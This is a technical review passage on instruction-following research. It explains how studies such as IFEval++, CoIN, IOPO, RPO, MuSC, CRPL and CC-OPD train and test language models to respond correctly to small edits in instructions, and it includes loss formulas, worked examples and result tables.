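Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two datasets and measured reliable@10, the share of IFEval++ groups in which the model passes all ten prompts. One dataset was a random sample of Alpaca, whose instructions are largely unrelated to the test. The other had 6,623 prompts made by editing IFEval prompts in the same ways as the test: 2,303 rephrasings, 2,274 with distractors and 2,046 reconfigurations. Both runs lasted 312 steps. Reliable@10 started at 34.8%, fell slightly with Alpaca, and rose above 45% after 200 steps with the similar prompts.

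The rise of more than ten points is too large to attribute to chance, but its cause is unclear because the second dataset overlaps heavily with the test. Both come from the same 541 original prompts, and the researchers removed only exact matches. For each test group, the training data contains an average of about 12 examples derived from the same original prompt. A model tested on a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep may have trained on the same request in slightly different words, along with a correct response. It could improve by learning to answer these 541 tasks without getting better at noticing edits. Researchers could test this by keeping some of the original prompts and all their variants out of training.

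The responses differ too. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the open model with the highest reliable@10 in the study, answered each of the similar prompts 16 times. The researchers kept only prompts with at least one response that passed the scoring program. Alpaca's responses came from an older model and went through no such check. Its instructions also probably contain few of the constraints that IFEval++ tests. Learning from a stronger teacher or practising those constraints could have raised the score even if every training prompt had been about a different subject. A dataset of prompts on different subjects, with the same kinds of constraints, the same teacher and the same check, would have been a more informative control than Alpaca.

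Dong and colleagues conclude that closely related examples improve reliability more than "the sheer scale of training data" does. Their experiment doesn't test scale, because both runs had the same number of steps.

They also tried DPO on the similar prompts, and it did worse than SFT. This result need not conflict with the FGIV results and is not evidence against using sibling responses, because the rejected responses were of a different kind. Each was another response by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to the same prompt, one that failed the check if there was one and otherwise the longest. The researchers suspect that many rejected responses were partly right and that penalizing them taught the model the wrong lesson. Rejecting the longest response also rewards brevity regardless of the instruction, which would be harmful when a prompt requires "at least 400 words".

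Training on altered wording could even make under-reaction worse if the edits are supposed to be harmless. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) found that removing stop words (very common words) from training instructions or shuffling their word order sometimes improved performance. But common lists of stop words include "not", "only" and "most", and some contrast pairs differ only in word order, so a model trained this way might learn to ignore differences that change an instruction's meaning. The study's benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, so they would probably not reveal this effect.

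### More reasoning and more attempts

Other methods raise reliability without new training data, which suggests a rival explanation, that a model may already be able to produce the right response but not do so dependably. Dong and colleagues varied how much four models reasoned before answering. More reasoning usually raised reliable@10, especially for GPT-5-mini. The researchers saw models inferring what the user wanted and adapting their responses in the written reasoning. But Qwen3-32B got worse with more reasoning, as it did on the altered puzzles described earlier.

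Repeated sampling had a larger effect. The researchers let a model answer each prompt several times with some randomness and counted the prompt as passed if any response met its constraints. With one attempt per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored far below the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but with three attempts it scored higher than Llama did with one. Scores levelled off at around 12 attempts.

For some constraints, this is good evidence that the ability was already there. A model that ignored a request for all capitals would almost never write an entire response in capitals by accident, so one success in 12 attempts shows that it can follow the instruction. But a model can meet a word limit by chance. Suppose it writes between 300 and 500 words whatever the prompt says, and half its texts have more than 400. With one attempt at each prompt, it passes both "at least 400 words" and "at most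 400 words" 25% of the time. If it gets 12 attempts at each and needs only one success, it passes both more than 99.9% of the time. The published scores combine both kinds of constraint, so they overstate how often the models could already do what the prompt asked.

The rival explanation doesn't rule out a benefit from better training data. If a model can give the right response but usually doesn't, training on verified examples could make that response the usual one. Qwen2.5-7B may have improved in this way on the similar prompts. Training it on its own verified responses, instead of those from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, would show how much of the gain depended on the stronger teacher.

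Repeated sampling also needs a reliable way to choose among the responses, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that one may be hard to find outside tasks like theirs. A program can count the words in 12 drafts and pick one that meets a length limit, but choosing the most casual of 12 messages requires a person or another model. A model that missed the change from "polite" to "casual" would pick the wrong message.

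## Training objectives that compare instructions as well as responses

SFT treats the two members of a contrast pair as separate examples, and nothing in its loss links them. Several methods published since 2024 do link them during training. Some score two instructions together, and others use an altered instruction to decide which responses or words to reward.

### Equivalent instructions

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, set out to reduce over-reaction. Their method, CoIN, works on a model's hidden representation of an example, which is the list of numbers it computes at the last token. Training pulls this representation toward that of the same example with a paraphrased instruction, and pushes it away from the representations of negative examples. The loss is

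L = −log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here h represents the original example, h⁺ the paraphrased one and each hⱼ⁻ a negative one. The function s is cosine similarity, and τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity. CoIN adds this term to the ordinary SFT loss.

CoIN's negative examples keep the instruction but change the input and the answer. If the task is to say whether a sentence is grammatical, a negative example has the same instruction, a different sentence and the opposite answer. Yan and colleagues chose these because negatives from different tasks barely improved robustness, since models could already distinguish them. But they never used a nearly identical instruction as a negative, so CoIN has no term that separates "at most 400 words" from "at least 400 words".

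The researchers trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, with CoIN and tested it on ten language tasks, using instructions with unfamiliar wordings, typos, substituted words and random strings. Its accuracy was on average 2.5% higher than that of a model given ordinary further tuning on the same data. Because the data was the same, the training objective probably caused the gain. The tests covered only edits that should not change the model's answer.

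### Matched and mismatched groups

Input-output preference optimization (IOPO), from Zhang and colleagues, does use near-identical instructions. Each training item has an instruction x₁ with its response y₁, and an altered instruction x₂ with its response y₂. The matched group pairs each instruction with its own response, and the mismatched group swaps the responses. Training raises the total reward of the matched group relative to the mismatched one. With r as the reward that DPO derives from the language model, the loss simplifies to

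L = −log σ(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ = r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂) and m₂ = r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁)

Each m is the margin that DPO would use for one half of a swapped pair. If the reward depends only on the response, m₁ and m₂ cancel, and the reward does no better than guessing.

The earlier DPO example, in which the model can give only a polite or a casual text message, shows how the two losses differ. In the table, β is 1 and the losses are in bits.

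| Result of training | Polite when asked | Casual when asked | IOPO loss | DPO loss, both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| More polite whatever the request | 92% | 20% | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| Better at both requests | 92% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Much better at one, worse at the other | 99.5% | 20% | 0.09 | 2.34 |

IOPO does not reward a model for becoming more polite regardless of the request. But it gives the last two rows the same loss, because it depends only on the sum of the margins, so a large gain on one instruction can offset a drop on the other. DPO on both halves of the swapped pair penalizes the lopsided result heavily. For a developer who cares about paired success, the ordinary DPO loss is arguably the better choice, as long as the data always contains both halves.

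Zhang and colleagues built TRACE, a training set of 119,345 instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each. IOPO, which compares instructions as well as responses, outperformed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by 8.15% on TRACE's own test and 5.91% on three outside benchmarks. It outperformed DPO, which compares only responses, by 2.18% and 2.83%, so comparing responses alone already provided most of the improvement over SFT.

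### Reversing the constraints that a response failed

IOPO needs a correct response to each instruction, which is hard to obtain when an instruction has many constraints. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, change the instruction to fit the response instead. Their method, RPO, has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to an instruction.
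2. Have a language model judge each response against each constraint.
3. Choose two responses that differ on at least one constraint.
4. For each of the two, reverse every constraint it failed, then prefer it to the other response under the new instruction.

Suppose a user asks for a polite message of at most 20 words. One draft is polite but has 30 words, and the other is casual and has 18. Each meets one of the two constraints, so a method that counts constraints can't rank them. RPO produces two comparisons. The first draft wins when the instruction asks for a polite message of more than 20 words, and the second wins when it asks for a casual message of at most 20. The two new instructions differ on exactly the constraints where the drafts differ, so the comparisons always form a swapped pair.

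The loss is the DPO loss with an added margin γg, where g is the number of constraints on which the responses differ. The target gap between the responses is therefore wider when they differ on more constraints.

On SysBench, which tests how well models follow system prompts, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in 55.9% of instructions before training, 66.7% after DPO and 71.3% after RPO. RPO beat DPO on all four models the researchers trained, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. It still led by 4.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B when each method had 5,000 pairs, so data volume doesn't explain the advantage. Averaged over SysBench's three measures, the same model scored 62.5 with DPO, 65.5 with RPO without the margin, and 67.1 with the margin. The margin therefore accounts for part of RPO's lead, and the other three points could come from the contrast between instructions or from better preferred responses, because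 reversal also guarantees that the preferred response breaks no constraint.

Another experiment gives some evidence against the idea that the smallest contrasts teach the most. Huang and colleagues trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by how many constraints separated the responses. Training on pairs separated by one constraint, which are the closest to contrast pairs, led to a score of 67.7% on the same SysBench measure, compared with 70.3% for two constraints and 69.9% for three or more. The researchers suspect that errors by the judge model lowered the one-constraint score, since a single mistake can reverse a comparison that rests on one constraint. SysBench doesn't test small edits to instructions, so one-constraint pairs may still be the best for teaching models to respond to them.

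Some constraints are hard to reverse. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had slight errors, 8.4% were unacceptable and 2.4% involved a constraint with no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls." One unacceptable reversal turned "must end with an exclamation mark" into "must end with a period". A reply that ended with a question mark would break both constraints, yet RPO would label it correct for the new instruction. The prompt for reversing constraints also wrongly gives "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three", although exactly three satisfies both.

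### Dropping constraints

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) creates rejected responses by leaving constraints out of the instruction. A model answers the full instruction, then a version with about 30% of the constraints removed. DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second, with the full instruction as the prompt for both. The method needs no stronger model or outside judge, but it doesn't check that the second answer breaks any of the omitted constraints. For example, a message to a supervisor will probably be polite even if "Be polite" is missing from the request.

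With this method, the share of instructions in a benchmark called CFBench that Llama-3-8B met in full rose from 24% to between 30% and 34%, depending on the training data and the experiment. The researchers also tried two other ways of altering the constraints:

| Change to the constraints | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 36% |
| Drop some | 34% | 43% |
| Replace some with unrelated ones | 28% | 39% |
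| Negate some | 28% | 37% |

Negating instructions did little in MuSC, whereas RPO depends on it. *MuSC* attributes this to negated instructions producing responses too different from the original to be useful. Another likely reason is that MuSC uses the altered instruction only to generate a bad response, while RPO also trains the model to follow the altered instruction. MuSC therefore always prefers the response to the original instruction, and a reward that favours elaborate responses could rank many of the pairs correctly without using the instruction.

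MuSC also compares instructions at the level of single tokens. It weights each token by the ratio between the model's uncertainty at that point under the full instruction and under the reduced one. This comparison was evidently important, because Llama's score fell from 34% to 28% when the weights used uncertainty under only one instruction.

### Choosing how the acceptable responses overlap

All these methods either leave out edits that change an instruction but keep some old answers acceptable, or treat the old and new instructions as opposites. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies edits by the relation between A(x) and A(x′). One set may contain the other, the two may partly overlap, or they may have nothing in common. The paper's method, CRPL, uses DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model, to edit every constraint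 in all three ways.

For partial overlap, suppose that "at least 400 words" becomes "between 300 and 500 words":

| Response | At least 400 words | Between 300 and 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| 350 words | Fails | Passes |
| 450 words | Passes | Passes |
| 600 words | Passes | Fails |

CRPL makes four comparisons from these. Under the original instruction, the 600-word and 450-word responses each beat the 350-word one. Under the edited instruction, the 350-word and 450-word responses each beat the 600-word one. The two comparisons between the 350-word and 600-word responses form a swapped pair. The 450-word response wins under both instructions, which should discourage a model from changing its answer just because the wording changed. No swapped pair is possible when every response that fits the stricter instruction also fits the looser one.

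To sort responses into these groups, DeepSeek writes a separate checking program for each constraint. A program has to run and get at least five of six test cases right, or DeepSeek writes it again.

Li and colleagues trained on 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested on the other 108, which avoids the overlap that weakened Dong and colleagues' experiment. They also scored each kind of edit separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose constraints Qwen2.5-7B fully met. The two containment columns cover edits that loosen a requirement and edits that tighten it.

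| Training | Original | Containment 1 | Containment 2 | Partial overlap | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| CRPL | 90.7 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 |

AutoIF generates new instructions along with programs to check them. Its score on the original prompts is 74.1% in the paper's main results and 84.1% in the comparison of edits. Both scores are improvements, but AutoIF didn't improve results on any kind of edited prompt, so gains on ordinary prompts don't always carry over to edited ones.

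Rejection sampling, which pairs passing responses with failing ones for the same prompt, is a stronger control. It used the same number of preference pairs as CRPL, about 12,000, and DeepSeek wrote the preferred responses for both. CRPL still did better on every kind of edit. The scores are consistent with a test of 80 prompts per kind, in which case each lead would be five to nine prompts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of contrasting instructions, because CRPL trains on many more distinct instructions and takes its rejected responses from DeepSeek instead of from the model in training.

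The researchers don't report paired success, but the disjoint column lets us put bounds on it. If its 80 edits belong to 80 different prompts among the 108 originals, CRPL's paired success on them is at least 56%, even if it never fails both members of the same pair. The untrained model's is at most 51%. Since no response fits both members of a disjoint pair, the CRPL model must change its answer more often than the untrained model when the instructions require it. These bounds don't show whether CRPL does better than rejection sampling, whose paired success could be as high as 62.5%.

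It is less clear whether CRPL helps more on edited prompts than on the originals. Qwen gained 19.5 points on the originals and an average of 13.5 on the edits, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.4 points on the originals and 16.0 on a separate set of 200 edited prompts. Li and colleagues made those 200 prompts with the same procedure as the training data, which may favour their method.

Leaving out any one relation lowered Qwen's score on the originals from 90.7% to between 82.9% and 85.9%. Disjoint edits mattered most, unlike negation in MuSC, though the least and most harmful omissions differed by only about three prompts. The stronger teacher also contributed a lot, since Qwen scored only 76.9% when it trained on its own responses instead of DeepSeek's.

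### Removing one constraint at a time

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare instructions word by word in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*. Their method, CC-OPD, builds on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The student generates a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token. In the ordinary version, each token's reward is log P_T − log π, where P_T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's.

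CC-OPD has the teacher score the same response again with one constraint deleted from the instruction, and repeats this for every constraint. For constraint cᵢ and token t, the shift is

δᵢ(t) = log P_T(t | all constraints) − log P_T(t | all constraints except cᵢ)

A positive shift means the constraint makes the token more likely. The method adds up the shifts for all the constraints, limits the total to between −5 and 5, doubles it, and adds it to the ordinary reward.

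The same pair of text messages illustrates what this rewards, again with invented probabilities. Suppose the student opens a casual message to the supervisor with "Dear". The teacher gives that word a probability of 2% with "Be casual" in the instruction and 40% without it. The shift is log(0.02/0.40), or −3.0, which becomes an extra penalty of 6.0. If the student opens with "Hey", and the teacher gives that word 50% with "Be casual" and 10% without it, the shift is +1.6 and the bonus is 3.2.

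Now suppose the instruction is "Be polite" and the student opens with "Dear". The teacher might give that word 45% with the constraint and 40% without it, because people usually write politely to a supervisor. The shift is only log(0.45/0.40), or 0.1, so following the constraint earns almost nothing extra. If the teacher gave "Dear" 2% under "Be casual", comparing the two instructions would give log(0.45/0.02), or 3.1. Deleting a constraint is therefore a weaker contrast than reversing it whenever the rest of the request encourages the same behavior. Deleting one of two overlapping constraints, such as "Be polite" and "Use formal language", can also produce little shift, because the other remains in place.

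The next table gives average scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks. The two reinforcement learning rows show results from training with a checker, where the reward depends either on meeting every constraint or on the share of constraints met.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 59.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, all or nothing | 37.5 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 41.7 | 62.4 |
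| Ordinary distillation | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Distillation with shortened instructions as extra data | 47.8 | 62.3 |
| CC-OPD | 51.4 | 64.3 |

The fifth row shows the effect of adding the instructions with one constraint deleted as ordinary training prompts, so that the student practises on many near-identical instructions. This raised the averages by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, while using the same shortened instructions as a comparison inside the reward raised them by 3.8 and 2.4. At least for deletions, how training used the similar instructions mattered far more than whether the training data included them.

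In an ablation on the smaller model, however, the average was 50.5 when the teacher compared the full instruction with one that had no constraints. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on comparing near-identical instructions. Deleting constraints one at a time added 0.9 points overall and about 0.6 on the four benchmarks that the researchers had not used to tune the method. Scoring each constraint alone against no constraints did worse, at 48.7.

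CC-OPD can pass on only the sensitivity the teacher already has. If deleting a constraint barely changes the teacher's probabilities, the student gets almost no extra signal. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained their teachers with reinforcement learning on checked constraints, so CC-OPD builds on that approach as well as being an alternative to it.

### Can a checker supply the missing signal?

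Reinforcement learning with a checker doesn't need a second instruction for comparison. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or judge model tests them against the constraints, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. In preference training, a learned reward can give a high score to a response that exceeds a limit such as "at most 400 words". With a checker, the developer can avoid this by choosing a test that matches the instruction, such as a word counter set to that limit.

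As in SFT, the model can still ignore a constraint if something else in the prompt predicts it. For example, if the requested tone always matches the recipient, the model can infer the tone from the recipient alone. Contrast pairs would remove this correlation, but so would assigning tones to recipients at random, even if no request appeared twice. A checker with randomly assigned constraints might therefore supply the missing signal without contrast pairs.

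Reinforcement learning would also need some successes to reinforce. If a model always answers politely, every response to a request for a casual message fails, so all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This may be why reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5-1.5B so little when only complete success earned a reward. Partial credit raised its average by a further 4.2 points, but did not bring a similar gain for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

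Li and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on edited instructions. They compared a Tülu 3 model trained with VerIF, the checker-based method from Peng and colleagues, with Llama-3.1-8B trained with CRPL. The VerIF model scored 85.0% on IFEval, three points below the CRPL model, and 55.5% on the 200 edited prompts, 9.5 points below. The larger gap on edited prompts suggests that a checker alone is less effective for small edits. However, the two models started from different versions, and CRPL's own generator produced the edited prompts.

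*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses 58 kinds of program-checkable constraint to test whether practice with some constraints helps models follow new ones. Later results on it are weak. The VerIF model that scored 85.0% on IFEval scored 23.6% on IFBench. Qwen3-4B's IFBench score rose from 29.9% to only 32.5% with reinforcement learning and to 37.6% with CC-OPD. Comparing instructions doesn't solve the problem either. CRPL training on IFEval prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.5 points on IFEval but by 5.5 on IFBench.

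Training also reinforces any wrong response that a checker accepts. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of checker on 108 responses, of which 81 were correct. A language model that judged whole responses accepted four of the 27 wrong ones and rejected 29 of the correct ones. DeepSeek's separate programs accepted no wrong responses and rejected 15 correct ones, and training on the data they selected gave a score of 85.4% instead of 80.8%.

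### Which studies test small edits

Most of these studies can't show whether the models became better at telling similar instructions apart. The experiments with IOPO, RPO, MuSC and CC-OPD use general benchmarks that score each response separately, such as IFEval, SysBench and CFBench. CoIN's test uses small edits, but only ones that should leave the answer unchanged.

CRPL is the exception, since Li and colleagues tested it on edits that change the requirements and reported results for each kind of edit separately. They already have the responses and a checking program for every constraint in the original and edited prompts, so they could calculate paired success by matching each edited prompt to its original. The same calculation for rejection sampling would show whether CRPL's comparisons between instructions improve discrimination.
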